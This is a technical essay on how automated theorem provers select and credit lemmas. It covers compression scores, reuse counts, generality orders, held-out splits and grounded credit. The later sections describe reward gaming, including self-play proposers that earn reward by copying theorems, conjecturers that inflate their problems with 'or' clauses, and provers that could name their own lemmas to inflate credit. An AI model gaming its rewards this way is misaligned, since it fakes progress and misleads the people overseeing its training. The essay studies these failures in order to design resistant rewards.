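Poesia and Goodman (2022), in *Peano*, applied a similar idea to formal mathematics. Their agent solves exercises from five algebra sections of Khan Academy, an educational website, starting from axioms such as a + b = b + a. After each batch of exercises, the program looks through the agent's solutions for sequences of two or more steps that use the same axioms in the same order. It generalizes each matching pair into a candidate tactic and scores the tactic t by

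$$u(t) = \frac{m(t)\,(|t| - 1)}{p(t)}$$

A tactic's score is the number of matching sequences in past solutions, multiplied by one less than the number of steps in the tactic, and divided by its number of parameters. A five-step tactic with two parameters and 10 matches scores 10 · 4 / 2 = 20. A two-step tactic with two parameters needs 40 matches for the same score, and a one-step wrapper would score zero however often it matched. Tactics that score above a threshold become new actions for the agent, and the program rewrites the old solutions with them before the next round of training.

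The agent mastered only the first two sections without learned tactics, but with them it eventually solved all the problems in all five. Poesia and Goodman illustrate why tactics help with an equation of the x + 5 = 8 type. An agent that picks its steps at random has a chance of about 10⁻¹² of solving it from the axioms alone. With 18 learned tactics, the solution takes three steps, and the chance rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The tactics add options at each step, but this lowers the chance by less than the shorter solution raises it.

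One of these tactics only replaces a + 0 with a. A mathematician would call that trivial, yet it saves a step each time and became part of the agent's toolkit for simplifying expressions. Some of the lemmas that helped Kaliszyk and Urban's provers were just as trivial. So a designer shouldn't ban facts just because they look obvious to people. The saving formula may penalise them too heavily, since it gives every one-line fact the same score of −2.

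Peano is at most indirect evidence for a compression reward on lemmas, because it learns tactics, which are procedures, rather than new theorems. Poesia and Goodman also compared the agent with and without learned tactics, but didn't test tactics chosen by a plain count, so we don't know how much the scoring rule mattered.

*Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) compresses proofs of easier problems to produce lemmas, then gives the lemmas to a prover called SGCD as additional axioms. SGCD had already proved 554 theorems from a fixed collection, and the lemmas led to proofs of 143 more. However, the 143 come from runs selected out of 100, and the median run proved only 31.5 new theorems. Some of the theorems also followed immediately from one of the supplied lemmas. The results suggest that compression can find useful lemmas, but the prover received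 no reward for finding them.

### Is compression a measure of mathematical value?

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, propose compression as a general account of what makes a theorem useful. In their view, a good library is small but allows many statements to be proved in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it improves this balance.

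Suppose the limit is five steps, and some statement has a ten-step proof in which L2's six-step argument appears once. With L2 in the library, that argument becomes a single step, so the proof takes five steps and fits within the limit. L1 doesn't bring anything new within reach, because the original fact was already there, and neither do wrappers. Bengio and Whitammer make the same point about an "ugly variant" of a known theorem, which gains nothing unless it is shorter or helps to prove more. Joining many theorems with "and" doesn't help either, since the combined statement is about as long as the separate ones put together.

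Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because there are infinitely many provable statements. Bengio and Whitammer suggest it may be enough to look at "how and how often" a theorem is used. But "how often" is the reuse count, with all the same problems, and they don't say how to measure the "how". They also say that a new symbol helps compression if it appears more than once. That standard is a little too low for lemmas, because a lemma used twice needs a proof of at least four lines to save any text.

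A deeper problem is that most provable statements aren't worth proving. Barkeshli and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a program starts with some true statements and repeatedly joins every pair with "and". Ten statements become roughly 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, all true and none interesting. A measure that treats all provable statements equally could favour lemmas that make such statements easier to prove, so somebody has to decide which statements count. Bengio and Whitammer propose using held-out theorems from Mathlib for a related test, in which a model guesses whether a statement is provable. That seems sensible, but it brings back the human judgement that compression was supposed to replace.

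Compression also depends on which proofs we compress and how we measure their length. L2 takes six lines if the prover writes out the algebra, but Lean can also prove it in one:

```lean
theorem L2 (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The saving then falls from 8 to −2, although the lemma and the theorems that use it haven't changed. If we counted the steps in the fully expanded proofs instead, L2 might again save a lot, because a single command can stand for a long calculation. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* similarly observes that powerful tactics can replace dozens of manual steps. Its bonuses for such features brought no obvious improvement, but they rewarded individual proofs, so this is only weak evidence about compressing a library.

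The score of −2 is arguably correct for a prover that can always find the one-line proof, since such a prover hardly needs L2. But another prover may need many attempts to find that line, and the length of the finished proof doesn't reflect those attempts.

Compression also undervalues deep lemmas that are used only once, because it measures text rather than search. The saving is −2 whether the lemma's proof takes one line or 300. Yet a lemma that marks the halfway point of a proof can make the proof much easier to find. With 10 options per step, a six-step search covers a million combinations. If the lemma splits it into two three-step searches, they cover 2,000 in total, which is 500 times fewer.

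Poesia and Goodman acknowledge a related weakness in their own method, which needs many examples of a tactic's use before it can identify the tactic as useful, whereas mathematicians sometimes need only one. Their example is Paul Erdős's lower bound for Ramsey numbers, which he proved with a surprising argument from probability. That one proof was enough to suggest the probabilistic method, a general technique now common in combinatorics. A score based on past uses would have given the technique no credit at the time.

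Barkeshli and colleagues suggest another measure, efficiency, that doesn't depend on the number of uses:

$$E(T) = \frac{m(T)}{l(T)}$$

l(T) is the length of the theorem's statement, and m(T) is the total length of all the statements in its simplest proof. A short theorem with a long proof scores highly even if nobody has used it yet. Because m(T) refers to the simplest proof, padding doesn't help, at least in theory. In practice, finding the simplest proof may be impossible, and L4, which restates a hard target theorem, would score highly again. Efficiency and compression therefore make opposite mistakes, and the essay presents both as possible starting points and not as finished answers.

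The paper also describes assigning rewards for new abstractions as "still an open research problem". Part of the difficulty is that a system exploring mathematics needs intrinsic rewards, which it calculates from its own activity instead of from problems set by someone else. The simplest intrinsic reward is for reaching anything new. That works for learning to solve a maze, but in mathematics it would reward endlessly joining statements with "and". Reuse credit and compression are more selective, but they are still intrinsic if the prover chooses the theorems that use its lemmas.

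An alternative is to base rewards on a natural class of outside problems. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions. A program could generate an unlimited supply of them and reward the agent for finding the solutions or proving that there are none. Lemmas would then be valuable if they helped with these equations, and copies and wrappers would earn nothing by themselves. But the choice of problems determines which lemmas look valuable, and a lemma that helps with thousands of similar equations may be useless for anything else.

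## Does credit for reuse favour lemmas that are too narrow?

A narrow lemma can collect as many uses as a general one if the training problems are near-copies of each other, or if the program counts every successful attempt at the same problem. Otherwise, reuse credit should discourage narrow lemmas, since a lemma that fits only one problem can't be reused on another. LEGO-Prover, whose lemmas *LLM Library Learning Fails* describes as overly specific, would have earned almost nothing from a reuse reward.

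### Ten variants of one inequality

Suppose that the training set contains ten theorems of the form a² + 9 + k ≥ 6a, one for each k from 1 to 10. The prover has stored L3 from the toy library, a² + 9 ≥ 6a, and cites it in all ten proofs. The Lean code below shows L3, the first of the ten theorems, and a held-out theorem:

```lean
theorem L3 (a : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + 9 ≥ 6 * a := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - 3)]

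theorem variant_one (a : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + 10 ≥ 6 * a := by
  linarith [L3 a]

theorem held_out (a : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + 25 ≥ 10 * a := by
  linarith [L2 a 5]
```

L3 has ten uses and nine reuses, but as stated it doesn't apply to the held-out theorem. The proof of that theorem cites L2 (a² + b² ≥ 2ab) with b = 5.

L2 would also work in all ten training proofs, so the two lemmas would get the same reuse count. If each lemma's proof takes six lines, the saving formula from the previous section also gives the same result for both: citing either one in ten proofs saves 9 · 5 − 2 = 43 lines. L3 may even have an advantage, because it looks more like the training problems and the prover can cite it without choosing a value for b. Once the library contains L3, the ten theorems already have short proofs, so the prover has little to gain from writing L2.

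### Near-copies in real training sets

A training set could plausibly contain ten near-identical theorems. *ProofEvolve* had to remove duplicates from Lean Workbook, a collection of competition-style theorems, before using it to test a library. Of 20,554 theorems with verified proofs, it removed 6,935 that were exact copies apart from variable names and 2,651 near-copies, leaving 10,968. The largest group contained 106 versions of the same theorem, so a lemma that restated it could have been reused around 105 times.

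Carefully edited libraries have fewer duplicates, but they still have some. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) compared 286,264 statements from Mathlib and two smaller Lean libraries and found 7,525 groups of equivalent ones. Many are harmless, such as old names that the libraries keep alongside new ones. But the search also found 1,747 redundant proofs, most of which Mathlib's duplicate checker misses. The groups don't include theorems that differ in a constant, like the ten inequalities above, so they understate the number of near-copies.

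Mathlib contributors also tend to write blocks of similar theorems about one concept. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about quaternions, which extend the complex numbers. Two neighbouring theorems about conjugates of products have identical one-line proofs, and both cite the lemma `conj_mul`. That lemma is a good one, because it gives the conjugate of any product. Reuse among near-copies is therefore not evidence that a lemma is good or bad.

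A designer can group theorems that are near-copies and count at most one use per group. L3 would then have one use and no reuses. Grouping the theorems well is the hard part, and a later check found many near-copies that even ProofEvolve's cleanup had missed.

Storing narrow variants can also do harm, because near-duplicates may crowd out other facts that a proof needs. *Lemma Mining over HOL Light* (2013) raises this concern even about theorems that people chose to name.

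### Repeated attempts and restated targets

A narrow lemma can also gain many uses from a single theorem if the program counts every accepted proof. Suppose the prover attempts T5 eight times in each of ten training passes, and half of the 80 attempts succeed by citing L4, the lemma that restates T5. L4 then has 40 uses and 39 reuses. If the program counts each theorem only once, L4 has one use and no reuses.

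That fix stops working if T5 has near-copies in the training set, because L4 will probably fit those too. Excluding restated targets directly requires testing whether the lemma made the problem easier. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (Nagashima and Goc, 2026) lists three conditions for a good intermediate lemma: it must help to prove the goal, be provable, and be easier to prove than the goal. L4 meets the first two but not the third.

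Nagashima and Goc's system proposes candidate lemmas for a difficult goal, discards those for which it finds a counterexample, and checks whether the goal follows from the remaining candidates. A lemma that restates the goal would pass both checks. Nagashima and Goc accept that they can confirm the third condition only afterwards, when the program has proved the lemma with less computation than the goal needed. A reuse reward could apply the same condition and give no reward for L4 if finding its proof took as many attempts as proving T5 directly.

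### When is one lemma more general than another?

A statement P is more general than a statement Q if we can turn P into Q by substituting expressions for P's variables, but can't turn Q into P in the same way. For example, A → A (read "A implies A") is more general than (A → B) → (A → B). Replacing A with A → B in the first formula gives the second. No substitution turns the second into the first, because both sides of the second formula's main arrow would still be implications.

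Many pairs of lemmas aren't comparable in this order. For example, neither L2 nor n + 0 = n is a special case of the other. We can therefore use the order to remove redundant lemmas, but not to rank a whole library.

In arithmetic, the order also depends on how much calculation we allow after the substitution. L2 with b = 3 is a² + 3² ≥ 2 · a · 3, which becomes L3 only after simplification. If we allow any amount of algebra, L3 is no longer narrower than L2, because replacing a with a − b + 3 in L3 and simplifying gives (a − b)² ≥ 0, which is L2 rearranged. The held-out theorem follows from L3 in the same way, with a − 2 in place of a. So L3 is narrow only for a prover that doesn't find these substitutions, but that is probably most provers most of the time.

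### A library chosen by generality and difficulty

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, use this order to choose lemmas for a library. Their agent works in propositional logic and starts with no human theorems or proofs. Its formulas contain only variables, implication and a symbol for "false", with ¬A (not A) as shorthand for "A implies false". It has three axioms:

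- Ax1: A → (B → A)
- Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The only rule of inference is Modus Ponens (MP), which derives Y from X and X → Y. A system with a few axioms and hardly any rules is called a Hilbert system. It can prove every valid formula of propositional logic, but the proofs are often hard to find.

The agent builds each proof on a stack, a pile of formulas to which it adds at the top. Three of its actions put an axiom on the stack. The fourth, MP, removes the top two formulas and replaces them with the conclusion that follows from them, filling in variables where necessary. The proof of A → A takes five actions:

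| Action | Stack afterwards, with the top formula last |
|---|---|
| Ax1 | A → (B → A) |
| Ax1 | A → (B → A); A → (B → A) |
| Ax2 | A → (B → A); A → (B → A); (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) |
| MP | A → (B → A); (A → B) → (A → A) |
| MP | A → A |

Whenever the stack contains exactly one formula, the agent has proved that formula, whatever its goal was. The program saves the formula as a goal for later attempts. It also trains the policy, a small neural network that chooses the next action, to repeat the steps that led to the proof. The process uses no numerical reward.

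One generation of training consists of 25 rounds of 8,192 attempts, each at most seven actions long. The program then chooses lemmas in two steps. It first discards every theorem that is a special case of another candidate. Then it ranks the others by how reliably the current policy can prove them again, and takes those with the lowest scores:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m + 1}{n + 2}$$

Here n is the number of times the theorem served as a goal and m is the number of times the agent proved it. The added constants keep a single failure from counting too much. A theorem that the agent tried once and failed to prove scores 1/3, while one it tried 98 times without success scores 1/100, though both have a success rate of zero.

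Each chosen lemma becomes a new action that puts the whole lemma on the stack in one step. Deriving A → A from the axioms takes five of the seven actions allowed, but citing it as a lemma would take only one. The program then trains a new policy with the larger set of actions. Over six generations, it added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 lemmas, for a total of 38.

So the method selects lemmas for being general and hard to prove, and gives no credit for their reuse in later proofs. This avoids some of the problems above, since proving the same theorem repeatedly lowers its priority. But, as with Minimo, the method can select theorems that are difficult but not useful.

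The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including nine (30%) of a set of 30 textbook problems that had played no part in training. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting solved seven (about 23%) in the same Hilbert system without lemmas. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the agent made about 1.2 million attempts over the six generations, so the results don't show that the agent is the better prover, and Ota and colleagues don't claim that it is.

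Ota and colleagues ran a more interesting test by giving the lemmas to different provers. The success rates of GPT-4o and the GPT-5 variants went up when the lemmas were added to the prompt. They describe three problems that GPT-5 at its highest setting solved with the lemmas after failing without them. Each model had one attempt per problem, so some of this could be luck. They also compared these lemmas only with no lemmas, so the test doesn't show whether the generality filter and the ranking chose better lemmas than a random draw or a reuse count would have.

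One lemma from those successful proofs, Thm5, looks like something no mathematician would ever write down. In full, it contains 11 arrows and 12 occurrences of variables. It is easier to read with P for A → (B → C) and Q for (A → B) → (A → C):

$$(P \to (Q \to D)) \to (P \to D)$$

By Ax2, P implies Q, so Thm5 lets a proof drop Q as a separate condition when it already has P. GPT-5 used Thm5 with another lemma to prove (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)), which means that implications can be chained.

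Thm5 would do badly on most tests that judge a lemma by how it looks. Its 23 symbols are of only two kinds, so it scores 2/23, or about 0.09, on Vallander's beauty measure. Thm2, which GPT-5 used in two of the three proofs, is just Ax2 with an unrelated condition D inserted, and a reviewer could easily mistake it for padding. There may well be proofs of the same problems that need neither lemma, but deleting them for looking odd or too specific would have removed lemmas that a prover later used.

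### Lemmas that are too general

Rewarding generality can also favour lemmas that are too general to be useful. The lemma "if x − y ≥ 0, then x ≥ y" applies to every inequality in the example, including the held-out one. But to prove a² + 25 ≥ 10a with it, the prover must first show that a² + 25 − 10a ≥ 0, which is the same problem. The lemma could be used 11 times, one more than L3, without saving any work.

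Nagashima and Goc describe two extreme lemmas. "True" is trivial to prove but leaves the goal as hard as before, while "False" would make every goal easy but can never be proved. A good lemma lies between them and usually has hypotheses that are easier to check than the goal.

ProofEvolve can apply a stored lemma whenever its conclusion matches the current goal, and any hypotheses it can't immediately prove become new goals. If lemmas earned credit as soon as they were applied, a lemma could earn it just by having a conclusion that matches nearly every goal, even if its hypotheses were never proved. Giving credit only after the kernel accepts the whole proof is safer, but a lemma would still get full credit when the difficult part of the proof is elsewhere.

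Researchers met this problem in the 1980s, when they built programs that turned the solution of one problem into a general rule for later ones. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, argued that the total benefit of applying such knowledge must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. A simple version of this condition is

$$k \cdot s - n \cdot c > 0$$

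where k is the number of times the program applies the rule, s is the time saved per application, n is the number of times it tests the rule and c is the time per test. If a prover tests a lemma on 1,000 goals at 0.1 seconds each and applies it 20 times, saving 3 seconds each time, it spends 100 seconds to save 60. A reuse count would give that lemma 19 reuses. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* notes that the overhead of learned rules often exceeds their benefit, so that a program can take longer to solve problems after learning than before. Segre (1987), in *On the Operationality/Generality Trade-Off in Explanation-Based Learning*, measured both sides of the tradeoff between a rule's generality and its ease of use.

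But a more general lemma isn't always harder to work with, and sometimes it's the only version that the prover can prove. Nagashima and Goc's main example compares two programs that reverse a list. The first, rev1, moves the items one by one onto a second list that starts out empty. The goal is to show that it gives the same result as rev2, which has no second list. Induction on the length of the list fails, because the second list is no longer empty after one step and the induction hypothesis covers only the empty case. The more general lemma allows any second list ys:

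$$\text{rev1}(xs, ys) = \text{rev2}(xs) + ys$$

The plus sign joins two lists. The induction works with this version because the hypothesis covers any second list. The original goal is the case where ys is empty.

A program can therefore try to generalize a lemma right after writing it, instead of waiting for reuse counts. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* does this for proofs about equations. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes giving automated provers a more general version of each lemma and adopting that version if its proof is the shortest they find. *A Divergence Critic for Inductive Proof* presents an older program that sometimes replaces several lemmas with one generalization and uses a disprover to reject false generalizations. *DreamProver* also abstracts its lemmas before keeping them.

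### Counting only held-out uses

The most direct remedy for narrow lemmas is to give credit only for uses in proofs of held-out theorems. In the example, L3 would then get no credit and L2 would get credit for one use. This remedy doesn't help with overly general lemmas, because "if x − y ≥ 0, then x ≥ y" applies to held-out inequalities as easily as to others.

A theorem used to decide which lemmas earn credit is also no longer held out, because it influences the library. The designer needs one set of theorems for writing lemmas, a second for assigning credit, and a third kept unused until the final test. If training continues long enough with the same credit set, the prover may learn to write lemmas that are still too narrow because they fit that set and little else.

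The split between the sets matters just as much. If the designer holds out each theorem at random with a probability of 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten variants is held out, in which case L3 still earns held-out credit.

Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much random splits flatter a prover. They tested ReProver, a prover that retrieves facts from Mathlib, on a random split and on a stricter one in which every test proof uses at least one fact that no training proof uses:

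| Method | Proved, random split | Proved, stricter split |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% |

They argue that random splits let a model prove theorems by memorizing the proofs of similar ones. That may explain part of the drop, but not all of it. `tidy` is a Mathlib tactic that uses no machine learning, so it can't memorize proofs, yet its success rate fell even more steeply than ReProver's. The theorems in the stricter test set must also be harder.

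Removing near-copies with hand-written rules isn't enough either. After cleaning up Lean Workbook, ProofEvolve held out 1,000 theorems and built a library from the prover's own proofs of the rest. Five language models then compared each held-out theorem with the 64 most similar library entries. For 256 of the theorems, more than a quarter, at least two models flagged a near-duplicate, and for another 120 only one did. All five models were versions of Claude, so they may have missed some of the same cases.

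On the remaining 744 theorems, showing the prover eight relevant proofs from the library raised its success rate from 49.5% to 53.4%, while eight random proofs raised it only to 49.6%. So the library still helped after a thorough check for duplicates. In 322 of the 351 cases where the relevant proofs made the difference, the new proof wasn't a verbatim copy of any of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because changing a single constant avoids a verbatim match. The team scored only the 744 theorems, so we don't know how much the near-duplicates would have exaggerated the gain.

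Other researchers separate the sets more strictly from the start. *DAPS* (2026) holds out entire Mathlib files, which keeps most blocks of similar theorems together. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) puts all variants of a theorem on the same side of the split. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) goes further by comparing the proofs themselves, with variable names and constants removed. It discards any training example whose outline nearly matches that of a benchmark proof.

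That last test would catch the ten variants if one of them ended up in the held-out set. But it would probably also flag a² + 25 ≥ 10a, the theorem that showed L2 to be the better lemma, because its direct proof differs from L3's only in having a 5 where L3 has a 3. If the held-out theorems have nothing in common with the training theorems, no lemma will fit both, and L2 will score zero along with L3. The distance between the two sets therefore determines how general a lemma has to be to earn credit. Changing only the constants is enough to favour L2 over L3, while holding out a whole branch of mathematics would favour only the few lemmas that carry over to other branches.

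## Can lemmas earn credit by supporting one another?

The kernel rejects circular proofs, but lemmas can still earn reuse credit from one another without helping to prove any target theorem. A designer can prevent this by starting all credit at target theorems, although a sound new theory may then earn nothing for a long time.

### Circular proofs

A proof may cite only statements that the kernel has already accepted. In the earlier example, `swap_wrap` can cite `swap_copy` because `swap_copy` comes first in the file. If the proof of `swap_copy` cited `swap_wrap`, Lean would report an error, since `swap_wrap` wouldn't exist yet. If we draw an arrow from each lemma to the lemmas it cites, every arrow points to an earlier lemma, so no path leads back to its start. The result is a directed acyclic graph.

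Circularity can come back when a program combines two libraries. Suppose two copies of a prover work in parallel on lemmas A and B. One copy proves A in 20 lines and derives B from it in one line. The other proves B in 20 lines and derives A from it in one line. Both libraries are valid, but if the program merges them by keeping the shortest proof of each lemma, it keeps the two one-line proofs and discards both 20-line proofs. The kernel will reject the result in any order, because whichever lemma comes first cites one that doesn't exist yet. A safe merge keeps one library as it is, then goes through the other in order and adds only the missing lemmas.

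Merging can also create a cycle in the citation record of a valid library. If A helps to prove B, and B later helps to prove a copy of A, a program that treats the copy as A will record that A and B depend on each other. A recursive count of uses would then never finish. Kaliszyk and Urban avoid this when they merge lemmas that differ only in their variable names. Their program redirects each citation to the earliest copy but keeps the proofs of later named copies as separate entries, so every entry still cites only earlier ones.

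### Equivalent statements

Two equivalent statements can support each other without breaking the kernel's rule. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is equivalent to the statement that every whole number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first statement implies the second because subtracting 2 from an even number greater than 5, or 3 from an odd one, leaves an even number greater than 2, which is the sum of two primes. The second implies the first because, for any even n greater than 2, n + 2 is the sum of three primes. Since n + 2 is even, one of those primes must be 2, so the other two add up to n.

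A prover can prove both implications and store them as lemmas. To prove the two-prime version, it applies one lemma and gets the three-prime version as its new goal. It then applies the other lemma and gets the two-prime version again. If a lemma earned credit each time the prover applied it, the prover could repeat this loop and collect credit indefinitely without making progress on Goldbach's conjecture.

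Giving credit only for complete proofs prevents this loop, but a lemma can still move the difficulty instead of reducing it, for example by restating its target. Kaliszyk and Urban define a test that limits this by allowing a guessed lemma only if an automated prover can prove it from the original library. A looser test also allows lemmas that follow from such lemmas, and so on up to a fixed number of steps. Neither version of Goldbach's conjecture would pass either test.

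### Forty-five uses and no target theorem

Suppose a prover writes ten lemmas, and each proof cites all the earlier lemmas. The second proof contains one citation, the third contains two, and so on up to nine in the tenth. That makes 45 uses, 36 of which are reuses, though the prover hasn't proved any target theorem. With n lemmas there are n(n − 1)/2 uses, so 100 lemmas would produce 4,950. Pruning the proofs would remove unnecessary citations, but each proof may really depend on the earlier lemmas even if the whole set is useless for proving anything else.

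Website owners have used the same trick to raise their search rankings, by creating pages that link to one another. PageRank limits the effect by dividing a page's score among its links, but every page also gets a small base score, even if nobody links to it, and these base scores can circulate within a closed group of pages. In the group of ten lemmas, with f = 0.85, lemma k scores 1 + 0.85/k times as much as lemma k + 1. The first lemma therefore scores about 7.4 times as much as an uncited one.

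### Starting credit at target theorems

The remedy is to drop the base score and let credit enter only through target theorems:

$$u_i = e_i + \gamma \sum_{j \,:\, i \in d(j)} u_j$$

Here e_i is the number of target theorems whose proofs cite lemma i, and the sum covers all stored lemmas j that cite i. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, now discounts credit by distance in the citation graph instead of by time. In the closed group of ten, every e_i is zero. The tenth lemma earns no credit because no proof cites it, so the ninth gets none from it, and so on down to the first.

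The table shows a small library of four lemmas with γ = 0.5. Two target theorems cite Y, and nothing cites Z:

| Lemma | Cited by | Uses | e | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | X, Y, Z | 3 | 0 | 0.5 · (1 + 2 + 0) = 1.5 |
| X | Y, Z | 2 | 0 | 0.5 · (2 + 0) = 1 |
| Y | Two target theorems | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

W has the most uses, but Y earns the most credit. Z's citations add nothing, so the prover can't raise W's credit by writing more lemmas like Z. Since the graph has no cycles, a program can calculate all the values in one pass from the newest lemma to the oldest.

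Kaliszyk and Urban's recursive uses work much the same way with γ = 1, because an unnamed lemma that doesn't lead to any named theorem scores zero. But this protection fails if the prover can decide which lemmas get names. Naming its own tenth lemma would raise the first lemma's score from 0 to 256. For the same reason, a prover mustn't be able to declare its own lemmas to be target theorems.

Even with honest targets, one real citation can pay for a lot of padding. If a target theorem cites a single lemma that stands on its own, the total credit is 1. The next table gives the total if the prover spreads the argument over ten lemmas and the target cites only the last. In the final column, each lemma divides the credit it passes on equally among the lemmas it cites:

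| γ | Each lemma cites the one before | Each cites all earlier ones | Each cites all earlier ones, credit divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 512 | 3.83 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 38.4 | 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.36 | 1.11 |

The totals in the middle column are (1 + γ)⁹, so they grow exponentially with the size of the group. Dividing the credit prevents that, but it doesn't help with a simple chain, where each lemma cites only one other. A designer therefore needs both a division rule and a γ well below 1.

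A stricter rule would keep the total fixed. Each target theorem has one unit of credit to divide among the lemmas it cites. A lemma that cites others keeps a share of 1 − γ and passes on the rest, and a lemma that cites none keeps everything it gets. Ten lemmas then earn the same total as one. A wrapper can still take credit from the lemma it cites. With γ = 0.5 it takes half, which matters if different attempts wrote the two lemmas and training rewards each attempt separately.

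### Theories without a target theorem

Grounded credit is useless for a system with no target theorems, because every lemma would score zero. This is the case for Minimo, UseFor and the agent of Ota and colleagues, which all start from axioms.

A target doesn't solve the problem if it is far away. If the Kepler conjecture were the only target theorem, none of the lemmas in Flyspeck would earn anything until the whole proof was complete. With γ = 0.5, a lemma ten citations below the one that the final proof uses would then get only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, along a single path. A small γ reduces the credit for long chains of padding, but it equally reduces the credit for the long chains in a deep theory.

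One option is to give credit early, based on an estimate of how much a lemma will help. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) proposes this for a prover that improves by competing against slightly altered versions of itself. Suppose the competition uses 100 theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of Isabelle proofs, together with Goldbach's conjecture. Once the prover can prove the 100 theorems, it stops improving, because no small alteration enables it to prove Goldbach's conjecture. The proposal is to generate conjectures of intermediate difficulty and tag each with its estimated value for proving the target. The prover would then earn credit for useful intermediate results before anyone proves the target. But the estimate could easily be wrong, especially for an open problem, where nobody knows which steps lead to a proof.

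Another option, which doesn't require a target, is to measure how far the prover's knowledge reaches. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, represent theorems as points in a graph and connect two if any prover of a given type would have a similar success rate on both. In their model, a conjecturer proposes neighbours of theorems the prover already knows. They show that if the graph is well connected, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of training rounds.

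As Chen and Li point out, this growth can consist entirely of closely related theorems, such as more and more complicated arithmetic problems. They therefore suggest counting every theorem within τ steps of a known one:

$$K_\tau = \{x' : \text{some theorem } x \text{ that the prover can prove has } \text{dist}(x, x') \le \tau\}$$

If two provers each have six theorems, the one whose theorems lie in two separate clusters has the larger K_τ. Ten near-copies of a lemma would add hardly anything. But unlike grounded credit, K_τ gives pointless theorems the same weight as important ones, so a prover could raise it by exploring a new region of worthless mathematics.

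### Drift in closed self-play

In self-play, one model writes problems and another (or the same one) learns by solving them. In most experiments on how this goes wrong, the solver trains on its solutions instead of citing them later from a lemma library, so the results are only indirect evidence about reuse credit. But they show what a system may produce when it rewards itself for its own work.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose attempts at a problem supported one another directly. The model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. In some runs, it made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt got a higher reward when more of the others gave the same answer, whether or not it was correct. Without a strict check on which programs entered the training pool, accuracy fell from about 14% to below 1%, while the attempts came to agree almost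 perfectly. When the pool was limited to programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to 67% with the same reward.

A theorem prover's kernel is an even stricter check, so this kind of collapse is less of a concern there. But checking programs didn't keep Pu and colleagues' system learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed programs entered the pool, and progress stalled. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the system.

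Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, tried to measure how much there is to learn from such tasks. They look for the model P that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the length of what the model can't predict. The learnable information is |P*|. It is low for repetitive tasks, which need only a simple model, and for random ones, which no model within the compute limit can predict. During repeated rounds of self-play on coding tasks, this quantity fluctuated sharply instead of rising. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system needs to seek outside information. Their experiments are small, though, and they acknowledge that the measure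 is new and not yet widely validated.

Researchers have seen similar drift in formal mathematics. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when it starts from varied theorems. According to Chen and Li, STP needs hand-written filters to remove artificially complicated conjectures, and Minimo tends to make its conjectures longer instead of deeper.

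*CompassPlay* (2026) gives the clearest example of a restatement earning credit. Its proposer takes a theorem that the prover has already proved and writes a related conjecture. The reward is higher if training on the conjecture would change the prover's weights in the same direction as training on the original theorem. Copying the theorem is the easiest way to achieve this. After 75 rounds, 96% of the conjectures eligible for the reward were near-copies, and in a separate check, 77.5% were the original with only names and spacing changed.

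The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of tokens the two statements have in common. In the same check, renamed copies fell to 1.0%. After 150 rounds, the prover had solved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 when the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty. Each method was run only once, so that difference could be noise. When the reward depended only on novelty, the prover solved about eight fewer theorems on average than when it depended on difficulty, so being different from the original isn't enough. The original theorems in this experiment were target theorems, so tying credit to targets doesn't by itself keep out restatements.

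The best evidence for tying conjectures to targets comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which used the same 3,323 theorems. For each unsolved theorem, a conjecturer writes a simpler, related problem for the prover to practise on. The conjecturer gets no reward if the prover never solves the problem or if the problem is among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, its reward is one minus the prover's success rate. The full system multiplies this reward by a score from a guide, another copy of the model that rates each problem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved theorem.

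Without the guide, more than 80% of the conjectures eventually had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. The conjecturer produced far more problems that the prover could learn from, but the prover solved fewer target theorems. This resembles library inflation, except that it involves practice problems instead of lemmas.

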